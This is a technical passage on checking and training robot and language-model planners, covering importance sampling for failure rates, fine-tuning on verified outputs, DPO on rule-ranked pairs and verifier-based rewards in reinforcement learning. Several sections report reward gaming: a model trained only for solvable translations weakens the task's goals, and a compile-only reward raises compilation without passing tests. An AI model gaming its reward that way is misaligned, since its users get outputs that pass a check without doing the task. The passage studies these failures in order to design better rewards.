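The same planner in the same scenario crashed in 0%, 3% and 95% of runs, depending on who chose the noise. None of the search results is a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks conditions that are rare in use. To recover a rate, engineers have to weight each test by how common its conditions really are. This is importance sampling:

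estimated rate = (1 / N) × Σ w × L

- N is the number of tests, and Σ adds up all of them.
- L is 1 if the test ended in a failure and 0 if not.
- w is the probability of the test's conditions in use, divided by their probability in testing.

Suppose the hospital robot meets a wet floor on 1% of its trips, and engineers make the floor wet in half of 1,000 tests:

| Floor | Share in use | Share in tests | Weight | Collisions in 500 tests |
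|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 20 |
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |

The 20 wet-floor collisions in 1,000 tests give a raw rate of 2%. Each has a weight of 0.02, so the weighted rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.04%. A single collision on a dry floor would have added 0.2 percentage points, five times as much as all 20 wet-floor collisions together. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong if too few tests cover ordinary conditions in which failures also happen.

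Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by always drawing a fixed share of tests from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 1 divided by that share. The 3/n formula doesn't apply to weighted results, so they derive another upper limit:

limit = Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

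Z is the weighted rate, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For the wet floor, the three terms are 0.04%, 0.02% and 1.7%, so the limit is about 1.8%, which is worse than the 0.3% from 1,000 clean tests in ordinary conditions. The last term shrinks as N grows, so the method helps only with many tests. For a simulated drone with a true violation rate of about 1.37%, Dietrich and colleagues needed a million runs to get a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. Neither of their two examples has a failure rate much below 1%, so they don't show whether the method helps with very rare failures.

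Warner and colleagues describe their two searches as importance sampling but report no reweighted collision rate. Engineers can also estimate a collision rate with subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one run in ten brings two vehicles within 5 metres, one in ten of those within 1 metre, and one in ten of those to a collision, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000. Each step takes far fewer runs to estimate than the full rate would if estimated directly. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers in the driving industry say they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables remain a challenge.

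### Choosing a method

The number of tests needed depends on the violation rate that users can tolerate. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of independent tests, all without violations, that a statistical bound requires.

A statistical bound is a good choice if the team can run the required number of tests and draw them from the real conditions of use. It covers the whole system, including the cameras and motors. For a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 100, 300 tests are enough.

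If a team can't run the required number of tests, a proof is worth seeking, provided the rule concerns something small enough to verify, such as a written plan or the small network that makes the final choice of action in Corsi and colleagues' work. The team then has to justify its model of the system instead of its sample of tests.

A targeted search is useful if the team needs failures to fix, or if random tests have stopped finding any. It makes sense to run the search before attempting a long series of tests without a failure, since one realistic collision is enough to send the model back for retraining. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the cases where the model fails.

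Some hazards are too rare to test and too complex to prove anything about. For those, the team has to keep a shield or a human supervisor in place, or keep the robot out of situations where they can arise.

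## Fine-tuning on verified examples and ranked pairs

After a verifier checks a batch of outputs, engineers can train the model with supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that passed, or with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs in which one output satisfied more rules than the other.

### The two loss functions

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For supervised fine-tuning on verified outputs, the loss is

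loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(y | x)

- x is a prompt, and y is an output that passed the check.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y.
- N is the number of passing outputs, and Σ adds up all of them.

The loss falls as the passing outputs become more likely. Easy prompts can dominate the loss because they supply more examples. If nine in ten answers pass for one prompt and one in ten for another, the first supplies nine times as many. Engineers can prevent this by capping the number of examples per prompt.

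DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two outputs for the same prompt:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(β × [r(y_w) − r(y_l)])

r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

- y_w is the output that satisfied more rules, and y_l is the one that satisfied fewer.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, so r(y) measures how much more likely y has become.
- β is a positive constant, often about 0.1. A larger β usually keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
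- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- N is now the number of pairs.

At the start, r is zero for both outputs and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises r to 5 for the better output and lowers it to −15 for the worse, the loss drops to 0.13. But the loss is also 0.13 if r is −5 for the better output and −25 for the worse, because it depends only on the difference between the two values. In the second case, the better output has become about 150 times less likely than it was at the start, and the model may now write something that matches neither output in the pair. It is therefore still necessary to sample new outputs and check them when the loss is low.

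### How many pairs a batch yields

Four answers to one prompt form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, so 100 prompts yield at most 600. Two answers that satisfy the same number of rules give no preference, and each tie removes a pair:

| Rules satisfied by the four answers | Usable pairs |
|---|---|
| 14, 12, 11, 9 | 6 |
| 14, 12, 12, 9 | 5 |
| 14, 14, 9, 9 | 4 |
| 15, 15, 15, 9 | 3 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0 |

If the 100 prompts were spread evenly over these five rows, they would yield 360 pairs. Ties become more common as the model improves, so later rounds of training need more prompts or harder ones.

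The number of pairs also overstates the amount of data, because each answer appears in several pairs. For example, 18 answers to each of 20 prompts give 360 answers but up to 3,060 pairs.

### The 2023 driving experiment

Ranking answers with a model checker comes from the driving study. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 pairs of answers ranked by compliance with 15 traffic rules. To save memory, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them. A d × d weight matrix W becomes W + AB, where A is d × k, B is k × d, and k is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and k = 8, A and B together have about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

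According to Yang and colleagues' slides, the loss levelled off after about 100 passes through the data, and the model then gave the better answer in a pair the higher probability almost every time. That measures how well it learned the pairs, but the more useful test was running the model checker on new answers, collected every 20 passes. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%.

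They repeated the training five times with similar results, but changed only the order of the data between runs, so the repeats don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of pairs. An average above 90% can also include dangerous answers, since one that satisfies 14 of the 15 rules scores 93% and could still send the vehicle into a car's path.

Before fine-tuning, the model's steps for turning left at a traffic light with a left-turn arrow were to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. These steps broke a rule against turning left without a green arrow while a car is coming. After fine-tuning, the model wrote that the vehicle should stop if the arrow is not green and turn if it is. This plan satisfied all 15 rules, but it no longer included checking for oncoming traffic. The rule about oncoming cars applies only when the arrow is not green,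 so checking for them on a green arrow did not raise a plan's rank, even though it would protect the vehicle from a driver who runs a red light.

### Counting rules

A simple count treats a fatal breach like a minor one. Take two plans for a green light with a pedestrian in the road:

- **Plan A** drives straight through the pedestrian and stops at the next red light. It breaks one rule, which forbids going straight when a pedestrian is in front.
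- **Plan B** stops and never moves again. It breaks two rules, both of which require the vehicle to move off eventually after a green light.

Plan A satisfies 14 rules and plan B satisfies 13, so DPO would train the model to prefer plan A. DPO uses only which plan scored higher, so it treats a pair with scores of 15 and 14 the same as one with scores of 15 and 2.

The count also depends on how many rules cover the same hazard. Turning right into the path of a car from the left when the light is not green breaks three of the 15 rules as written, while hitting the pedestrian breaks only one.

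A rulebook avoids both problems. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines it as a set of rules with an order of priority, where each rule returns a number for how badly a behaviour violates it. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. If the pedestrian rule has priority over the progress rule, plan B ranks higher. Some rules may have no order between them, and plans that differ only on those rules form no ranked pair. *SLoSa* uses a simpler method, in which the verifier runs its checks in a fixed order and the first failure decides the outcome.

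Someone still has to set the priorities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that compares a rulebook's rankings with human preferences, notes that the best order often depends on the context. People also disagree. The typical annotator matched the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so no rulebook can match everyone.

### From the model checker to the road

Yang and colleagues also ran controllers from before and after fine-tuning in the driving simulator Carla. They recorded what the vehicle saw and did at each step and calculated the share of recordings that satisfied each of five rules. All five shares were higher after fine-tuning.

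They conclude that simulator runs can replace the model checker when nobody has a system model. The evidence for this is thin. Both methods detect an average improvement, but training depends on which answer in each pair ranks higher, and the methods could still disagree on many pairs.

The object detector's similar accuracy in simulated and real images is also weak evidence about real roads, because average accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors are ones that matter. Suppose that in each setting the detector misses 50 of 1,000 cars, and that 100 of the 1,000 are approaching from the left, so the vehicle has to yield to them. The detector could miss 5 of those 100 in the simulator and 40 on the road, and its accuracy would still be 95% in both.

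Fine-tuning on driving may also transfer poorly to other robots. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, retested the ranked-pair method against one that leaves the weights alone and rewrites the prompt after each failed check. On driving tests, the fine-tuned model satisfied 98% of the rules and the rewritten prompts 86%. They then tried both on three robots, with 20 tasks each:

| Share of rules satisfied | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
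|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned on ranked pairs | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The fine-tuned model still did better on unfamiliar robots than a model that had not been fine-tuned, but it lost much of its advantage. These scores are rough because they are based on two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm.

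### RepV, a learned stand-in for the model checker

Model checking needs a formula for every rule, and many rules exist only in English. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, trained a small network in October 2025 to extend the checker's verdicts to such rules. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, the interpreter, reads a plan and a rule in English. It decides whether the plan complies and explains why.
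2. Standard software turns the plan and the explanation into a list of 1,536 numbers.
3. A network with 197,000 parameters reduces the list to 10 numbers, which place the plan at a point in space.
4. A flat boundary divides the space into two regions, one where the interpreter tends to be right and one where it tends to be wrong.

The training data were 400 plans, each with a rule that had both an English and a formal version. The model checker supplied the correct verdicts. Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if the interpreter agreed with the checker:

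| Model checker | Interpreter | RepV's label |
|---|---|---|
| complies | complies | "safe" |
| complies | violates | "unsafe" |
| violates | complies | "unsafe" |
| violates | violates | "safe" |

RepV calls a plan "safe" when the interpreter's answer about it is correct, whether or not the plan is physically safe. A plan that drives into a pedestrian is therefore "safe" if the interpreter reports the violation. To get a verdict on the plan, RepV keeps the interpreter's answer in the "safe" region and reverses it in the "unsafe" region.

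The labels can also be wrong when a formula doesn't match the English rule. One rule tells the vehicle to wait for the green light before moving, but its formula forbids only going straight or turning left on red. An interpreter that correctly flags a right turn on red as a violation would therefore be marked wrong, and RepV would learn to override it.

#### The calibrated probability

RepV also estimates how likely its verdict is to be correct, using 400 further plans with known answers. It finds the centre of each region's points and measures the distance d from a new plan to the nearer centre. The estimate is

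probability = S / A

- A is the number of known plans within distance d of that centre.
- S is the number of those plans that have the same label as the centre.

In one case, the interpreter classified a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The plan's point was 1.10 from the "unsafe" centre and 1.25 from the "safe" one. RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied with the formula.

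The 97% probability is surprisingly high for a point almost midway between the centres because the formula counts every known plan closer to the centre as well as those at a similar distance. Suppose 90 plans lie close to the centre and all match its label, while 10 lie near the edge and only 7 of them match. A new plan at the edge gets 97 / 100 = 97%, although plans like it match only 70% of the time. The estimate is therefore least reliable for borderline plans, where engineers need it most. It also assumes that new plans resemble the calibration plans, which came from simulated driving.

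#### Accuracy and use in training

RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for a simulated car and an outdoor robot, and at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone. The driving tests used new wordings of the five formulas from training, such as "Red means stop; never ignore it", so only the legged robot and drone tests included new requirements. RepV was up to 15% more accurate than the language model GPT-4.1-nano working alone, but part of that gain may come from RepV's use of a stronger model, o1-mini, as its interpreter.

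Yang and colleagues then used RepV to choose training data for GPT-4.1-mini, which writes the plans. For supervised fine-tuning, they kept plans that RepV judged compliant with a probability of at least 0.8. For DPO, they generated two plans per task and marked the one more likely to comply as preferred.

| Training data | Examples | Training steps until compliance levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 400 | 1,000 |
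| Plans with high interpreter confidence | 150 | 270 |
| Plans selected by RepV | 150 | 175 |
| Pairs ranked by RepV | 200 | 120 |

Both models trained with RepV complied with the rules 10% to 20% more often than the other two. The test had 160 plans across the four robots, so the difference for any one robot is only a handful of plans.

The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, selecting plans with the model checker itself. The model checker produces the labels that RepV tries to predict, and it takes less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while the interpreter takes up to 3 seconds. RepV makes sense for rules that nobody has formalised, but for those rules engineers have no exact labels to check whether its verdicts are still accurate.

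### Training robots on their own successes

Supervised fine-tuning on verified outputs also works for robot movements. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, June 2026) presents such a system, VERITAS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the camera image to mark 5 to 10 points that the gripper should pass through. The policy then proposes several short movements at a time, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to this path. Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model runs only at the start.

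This selection alone raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 on real robots. To make the improvement last, Zhang and Shah kept the rollouts that completed their tasks and fine-tuned the policy to imitate them. The loss is the supervised loss above, where x is the camera images and the instruction, and y is the chosen movement.

After a version of π0 was fine-tuned on 656 successful rollouts in simulation, its success rate without the verifier rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points over four tasks. Most of the gain came from stacking blocks, where the success rate rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. If the average weights the tasks equally, gains on the other three averaged only about 3.6 points, which could be due to chance with 960 episodes in total.

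Zhang and Shah compared the robot's own rollouts with the same number of human demonstrations as training data on real robots. The policy picked up a computer mouse in 65% of attempts after training on 50 of its own rollouts and in 60% after training on 50 human demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference is one attempt. The results are consistent with their conclusion that the two kinds of data are about equally useful, but a test this small could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points.

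The path check doesn't cover safety rules, so fine-tuning could reinforce a movement that knocks over a glass unless engineers also discard rollouts that break a rule, as Peng and colleagues did with their demonstrations. The path also stays fixed if an object moves during the task. Selection can only choose from movements the policy already proposes, so a robot that succeeds in 1% of its attempts would need about 5,000 attempts to collect 50 examples.

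### What a counterexample adds

Yang and colleagues used the model checker's counterexamples to explain failures, but ranked the training pairs only by how many rules each answer satisfied. The two answers in a pair could differ in every line, including in ways unrelated to the rules. Both plans they print from the fine-tuned model are shorter than the originals, so the model may have learned partly to write shorter answers.

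Because a counterexample shows which action broke the rule, engineers can use it to build a more precise pair. For the right turn, the procedure could be:

1. Find the action that broke the rule and the last time the vehicle checked the relevant condition. It turned in step 5 but last looked for cars in step 4.
2. Change only the faulty step, so that the vehicle turns if there is no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right.
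3. Run the model checker on the corrected plan with all the rules, in case the change breaks another one.
4. Pair the corrected plan with the failed one. They differ in a single step, so the preference concerns that step.
5. Create similar cases, such as a right turn at a stop sign or a left turn with an oncoming car, and check each separately. Keep some of them out of training for later tests.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) automates much of this for text plans. A model with access to a correct plan marks the faulty parts of a failed one and explains what is wrong. The matching text from the correct plan becomes the training target. The method creates more examples by damaging verified plans, for instance by changing an object.

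Feedback on robot failures needs similar detail. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) argues that a useful signal shows where a rollout broke down, how far it got and which parts are worth keeping. If a robot grasps a jar well and then tips it, training against the whole rollout would also discourage the good grasp. *FailSafe* (2025) creates failures by shifting or rotating the gripper by random amounts or by making it do nothing. It then generates a recovery movement for each failure and keeps the movements that lead to a completed task.

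#### Finding more failures of the same kind

Training on counterexamples is older than today's foundation models. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) applied it to a network that finds cars in images. Their software composed road scenes from 14 settings, such as the background, the brightness and the position of each car. Because the software placed the cars itself, every image came with a correct label.

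The network had a precision of 0.98 on 750 ordinary test images and 0.62 on counterexamples, which were images the software had picked because the network got them wrong. Dreossi and colleagues then added 750 images to the 1,500 in the training set and tested on new counterexamples. Adding cropped, flipped or blurred copies of existing images raised precision by an average of 5 percentage points. Adding counterexamples raised it by 14 to 16 points, depending on how the software searched for them.

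They also recorded the settings behind each failure in an error table. In one pattern, the network missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When the software concentrated on settings that recurred in the table, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 from random settings.

Too many near-copies of one failure can teach the model little else. *VERIFAI* (2019), a later toolkit, therefore lets engineers choose between similar and varied counterexamples. In the 2018 tests, the search method that spread its samples most evenly gave the best overall results. Similarly, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that training data covering more of the possible states generally gave language models that write plans a better internal representation of how actions change the world.

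Dreossi and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The search took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Failures became harder to find, but the current network still did poorly on each new set. Retraining could also undo earlier progress. In the second round, the largest batch of new counterexamples raised precision on the first round's failures from 0.82 to 0.86. Three smaller batches lowered it to between 0.73 and 0.77, even though the first round's training images were still in the data.

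## Using a verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train the model on outputs that engineers have already collected and checked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs throughout training and the verifier scores them, so the model learns from the mistakes it currently makes. How engineers convert each verdict into a numerical reward matters because training increases whatever that reward measures.

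### From a verdict to a reward

*SLoSa*, published in October 2026, trains small language models to plan four kinds of robot task: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects between rooms, and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Each task has a safety constraint, such as tightening nut 1 before nut 2. A plan validator checks each plan, and the first failed check determines the range of the reward:

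| First failed check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format: the plan is unreadable or uses undefined actions or objects | −1 |
| Preconditions: an action is impossible when the robot reaches it | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Safety: the plan breaks the constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Goal: the plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| None | 1 |

A classical planner then sets the exact value within the range. It finds the length of the shortest plan to the goal from the start, d₀, and from the state where the plan failed, d₁:

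progress = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

reward = bottom of range + width of range × (progress + 1) / 2

Suppose the goal is ten actions away at the start, and the plan tries an impossible action when the goal is four actions away. Progress is 6/14, or 0.43, and the reward is −0.76. If the robot were instead 20 actions from the goal at that point, the reward would be −0.83. The reward ranges for different kinds of failure don't overlap, so progress can never make up for a worse kind of failure.

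*SLoSa* trains with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of plans with equal rewards. A yes-or-no reward would waste every group in which all the plans fail. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which translates mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, uses graded rewards for this reason. Groups in which every plan succeeds still provide no signal, and *SLoSa* doesn't generate replacements for them. With four plans per group, each succeeding independently 59% of the time, all four would succeed in 12% of groups. At a 76% success rate, all four would succeed in a third of groups. *SLoSa*'s training moves from short tasks to longer ones, which should keep some failures in the groups.

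### One group of four plans

Take a group with one successful plan, one unsafe plan, one with an impossible action and one that is unreadable, with rewards of 1, −0.5, −0.8 and −1. The mean is −0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.785. Each plan's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

| Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1 | 1.69 |
| Unsafe | −0.5 | −0.22 |
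| Impossible action | −0.8 | −0.60 |
| Unreadable | −1 | −0.86 |

Only the successful plan has a positive advantage, so training favours it alone.

If the successful plan is replaced by another plan with an impossible action, no plan succeeds and the unsafe plan has the highest reward in the group. Its advantage becomes 1.54, so training makes it more likely, almost as strongly as it favoured the successful plan before.

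This push is so strong because dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale. If three plans score −0.80 and a fourth scores −0.79, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, which is higher than that of the successful plan in the table. Jana and colleagues leave out the division because most of their groups have little spread, and dividing would amplify the noisiest ones. Without the division, the successful plan's advantage would be 1.33 and the unsafe plan's would be 0.28.

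### What SLoSa's training changed

The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on verified plans. To build this data, a planner solved each task without a constraint. The researchers then added a constraint that this plan broke, and kept the task only if another plan could satisfy it. They compared three training sets of equal size on the model Qwen3-4B, before any reinforcement learning:

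| Training data | Success | Reached the goal | Goal-reaching plans that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Constraint changes the plan in half the tasks | 53.0% | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| Constraint changes the plan in every task | 59.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

The model learns little about following a constraint from tasks where the constraint doesn't change the plan. The evidence for removing these tasks is weaker than it looks from the percentages, since the last two rows differ by only five unsafe plans (6 of 112 and 1 of 119) and the confidence intervals for success overlap. Including constraints at all had a far larger effect than removing these tasks.

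Reinforcement learning then improved all three models that *SLoSa* tested. Each figure comes from 200 test prompts:

| Model | Success | Impossible action | Safety violation | Goal missed | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% → 70.5% | 36.5% → 25.0% | 0.5% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 1.5% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | 62.0% → 74.0% | 30.5% → 18.0% | 1.0% → 0.0% | 5.5% → 7.5% | 1.0% → 0.5% |
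| Qwen3-14B | 67.0% → 76.0% | 30.5% → 22.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

For the 4B model, success rose by 11.5 percentage points and impossible actions fell by the same amount. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the models what the robot can do. Recorded safety violations stayed at 0.5% of plans. Supervised fine-tuning had left almost none to remove, so this test can't show whether the reward reduces them.

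The true rate of safety violations may also be higher, because the validator checks the safety constraint only if every action in the plan is possible. If a plan tightens the nuts in the wrong order and later tries to use a missing spanner, the validator counts it only as impossible. A quarter of the 4B model's final plans had an impossible action, and a robot that ran one of these plans without validation would carry out any unsafe steps before that action.

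Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the reinforcement learning stage used 500 tasks that were not in the supervised stage. The study has no comparison model that received supervised fine-tuning on both sets of tasks.

#### The comparison with commercial models

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 26.5% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31.0%. Most of their failures were plans that contained impossible actions. *SLoSa* takes this as evidence that size alone doesn't replace training on safety constraints. But all models had to give the plan without writing out any reasoning first, so the result only shows how well they plan under that restriction. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard block-stacking set and all 48 in an object-carrying set. It took about 100 seconds per problem,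 and those problems may not have included safety constraints.

Small models can run on the robot itself. On a Jetson Orin, a computer for robots, the 4B model used 3.9 gigabytes of memory and 18 watts of power, and typically took 18 seconds to write a plan.

#### Repair rounds and the robot arm

A model that plans better also needs fewer corrections. The researchers put Llama-8B into SafePilot, a system that returns the validator's error message to the model and asks for a new plan, for at most three rounds. The average number of rounds, including the first attempt, was 1.74 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.50 after reinforcement learning. Token use fell by 18%. The final success rates were 68.0% and 77.5%, respectively, so even the better model failed to produce a valid plan in more than a fifth of cases.

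They also tested the 4B model on a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks, with 30 trials for each version:

| | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the validator accepted | 17 | 19 |
| Accepted plans that failed physically | 4 | 5 |
| Completed tasks | 13 | 14 |

After reinforcement learning, 5 of 19 accepted plans failed on the arm because it placed a block too imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach. The validator's description of the task includes neither problem, so no reward based on its verdicts could teach the model to avoid them. The gain of one completed task in 30 is also too small to show a physical benefit.

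### Ranking the failures

*SLoSa* gives an impossible action a lower reward than a safety violation because an impossible action prevents the plan from running to the end. Fan and colleagues give the safety violation the lower reward, arguing that a safety constraint is an explicit rule, while an impossible action is a local mistake that doesn't necessarily create danger. Their order is safer if the robot might run a plan that hasn't been validated, because an unsafe plan can run to completion, whereas an impossible action often fails.

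With this order, reinforcement learning did reduce safety violations. Averaged over the same four kinds of task, they fell from 4% to 0.5% for Qwen3-14B and from 6.5% to 2% for Llama-8B. The order may not explain the reduction, because these models also had more violations left to correct after supervised fine-tuning.

Reward values are easy to get wrong. Fan and colleagues require that a worse kind of failure never score higher than a milder one, but their published ranges overlap, with impossible actions scoring −0.6 to −0.3 and missed goals scoring −0.4 to −0.1. A plan that tries something impossible near the end can therefore score higher than a safe, executable plan that misses the goal.

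*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of −0.1 for an impossible action and 0 for a syntax error. In a group with no better plan, this favours unreadable text over a nearly correct plan. The models still wrote mostly correct syntax, perhaps because they had already learned it in supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced valid plans for 78.1% of new problems in the ten domains it had trained on. Neither it nor the supervised model produced any valid plans in two unfamiliar domains. *SLoSa* tests its planners on new problems of the kinds they trained on, so its gains may not carry over to a new kind of task either.

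Sometimes a finished output should score lower than an unfinished one. Jana and colleagues give 0.50 to an incomplete proof of the right theorem and 0.30 to a complete proof of the wrong one. The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof of any theorem, so they also use Lean to try to prove that the model's theorem and a reference version imply each other. A robot would make the equivalent mistake if it produced a flawless plan for a different task.

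### Feedback on part of an output

GRPO gives every token in a plan the same advantage, so it can also discourage the correct steps of a failed plan. An earlier paper, *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by rewarding each token separately, using the checking tool's certificate, a report of what is wrong and where.

In one experiment, models translated plain-language descriptions into C++ programs. Tokens on a line where the compiler found an error earned 0, and all other tokens earned 1 + r, where r is the share of tests the program passed. A program that doesn't compile passes no tests, so with one faulty line out of ten, the tokens on the other nine lines earn 1. If a program compiles and passes three of four tests, every token earns 1.75. These are the results for the model CodeGemma 2B:

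| Training | Programs that compile | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Plus one yes-or-no reward per program | 54.9% | 12.8% |
| Plus a reward for each token | 64.0% | 28.8% |

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer detail of the token feedback. However, the token rewards also included test results, while the yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled. This extra information could explain much of the difference. Their chemistry experiments are a fairer comparison because both rewards came from the same checks. When a model predicted the product of a reaction, the tool penalised any atom that was not in the starting materials, which partially checks conservation of matter. Mistral 7B predicted exactly the right product in 10.4% of cases with yes-or-no feedback and in 21.3% with token feedback.

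Token-level feedback works only if the fault has a location in the output. A missing atom has none, so Jha and colleagues penalise the whole output in that case. A plan that omits closing a lid poses the same problem. The reported location can also be wrong. For example, compilers often report a missing closing brace at the end of the file.

The C++ results also show that a model can improve at what the reward measures without improving at the rest of the task. For another model, StableCode 3B, the yes-or-no reward raised the share of programs that compile from 12% to 48%, but the share that passed all tests fell slightly, from 10.0% to 9.2%.

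The risk is greater when the model writes the specification. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a model translates an English task into PDDL and a planner tries to solve the result. When the model was trained with solvability as the only reward, the planner solved 39.8% of the translations, but only 25.6% were both solvable and faithful to the task. A GPT-4o system without this training produced fewer solvable translations (35.5%) but more faithful ones (28.3%). The most common fault after training was a weakened goal. In *SLoSa*, the goal and the constraint are part of the task, so the model can't change them.

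### When the reward comes from a judge

Some requirements, such as that an explanation support its conclusion, have no formal check. In *Weather-R1*, Wu, Han and colleagues (January 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about weather charts. When they rewarded only correct answers and the right format, 33% of responses contradicted themselves, for example by reasoning toward option C but answering A. In 11% of responses, the reasoning was wrong but the answer was correct, so the reward reinforced the wrong reasoning.

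They therefore added a judge, the language model gpt-oss-20b. It reads the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the chart or the final answer, and picks the option that the reasoning best supports. If this matches the model's answer, the response earns a consistency reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × consistency + 0.6 × accuracy

| Response in the right format | Reward |
|---|---|
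| Correct answer, consistent reasoning | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, contradictory reasoning | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer, consistent reasoning | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer, contradictory reasoning | 0.1 |

A lucky guess still scores higher than a wrong answer with coherent reasoning. Even so, contradictions fell to 1.8%. Accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 51.4% without the consistency reward and 43.1% before training. On 324 science questions from another benchmark, the consistency reward raised accuracy from 79.5% to 86.5%. These scores measure agreement with an answer key, so they are the best evidence that the consistency reward helped.

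The 1.8% figure is less reliable because the judge that measured it also supplied the reward. Wu and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human annotations on roughly five of 300 responses. But training favours responses that this judge accepts, including any it accepts by mistake, so agreement could be lower on the trained model's responses. Checking this would require people to annotate a new sample. A plan validator doesn't have this problem, because its verdict follows from the rules and the task description, regardless of how the model has changed.

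GRPO can also amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose all five responses in a group are contradictory and otherwise score the same, but the judge wrongly passes one. That response gets an advantage of 2, and the other four get −0.5. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of contradictory responses, this happens in about one in ten such groups.

A judge's verdict is also harder to inspect than a validator's. A validator identifies the action that failed, and an engineer can confirm the failure by replaying the plan, whereas the weather judge returns only a letter. Jana and colleagues decided against using language models to reward faithful proofs because the models' verdicts vary from run to run and are slow to produce in large numbers. Speed was not a problem for Wu and colleagues, whose judge added only 0.55% to the time per training step.

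When a rule is formal, one can sometimes prove what a perfect reward means. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) converts a rule into an automaton with clocks, derives the reward from it, and adds the automaton's state to the inputs of a control policy. The paper shows that a policy with the maximum expected total reward of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. Training may not reach that maximum, and test runs can only estimate the expected total. For the weather model, a perfect consistency score would mean only that gpt-oss-20b judged every answer consistent with the reasoning given for it.

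Consistent reasoning can also be false. The judge isn't given the chart, so it can't check whether the reasoning describes the winds correctly. The trained model answers 47% of the questions wrongly and contradicts itself in less than 2% of responses, so at least 45% of its responses give consistent reasoning for a wrong answer. A forecaster may find these errors harder to notice than a contradiction.

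## Correcting models that generate physical fields

A plan validator returns one verdict per plan, but a physical equation gives a residual at every grid point of a field. Engineers can usually differentiate the residual, so they can also calculate how each value should change to reduce it. They can apply this correction in three places:

- During fine-tuning, a penalty or reward based on the residual changes the model's weights. New fields then take no longer to generate, but nothing guarantees that a particular field obeys the law.
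- A final layer in the network can adjust every output so that it obeys the law exactly. This works for simple laws, such as a fixed total, where the adjustment is a short formula.
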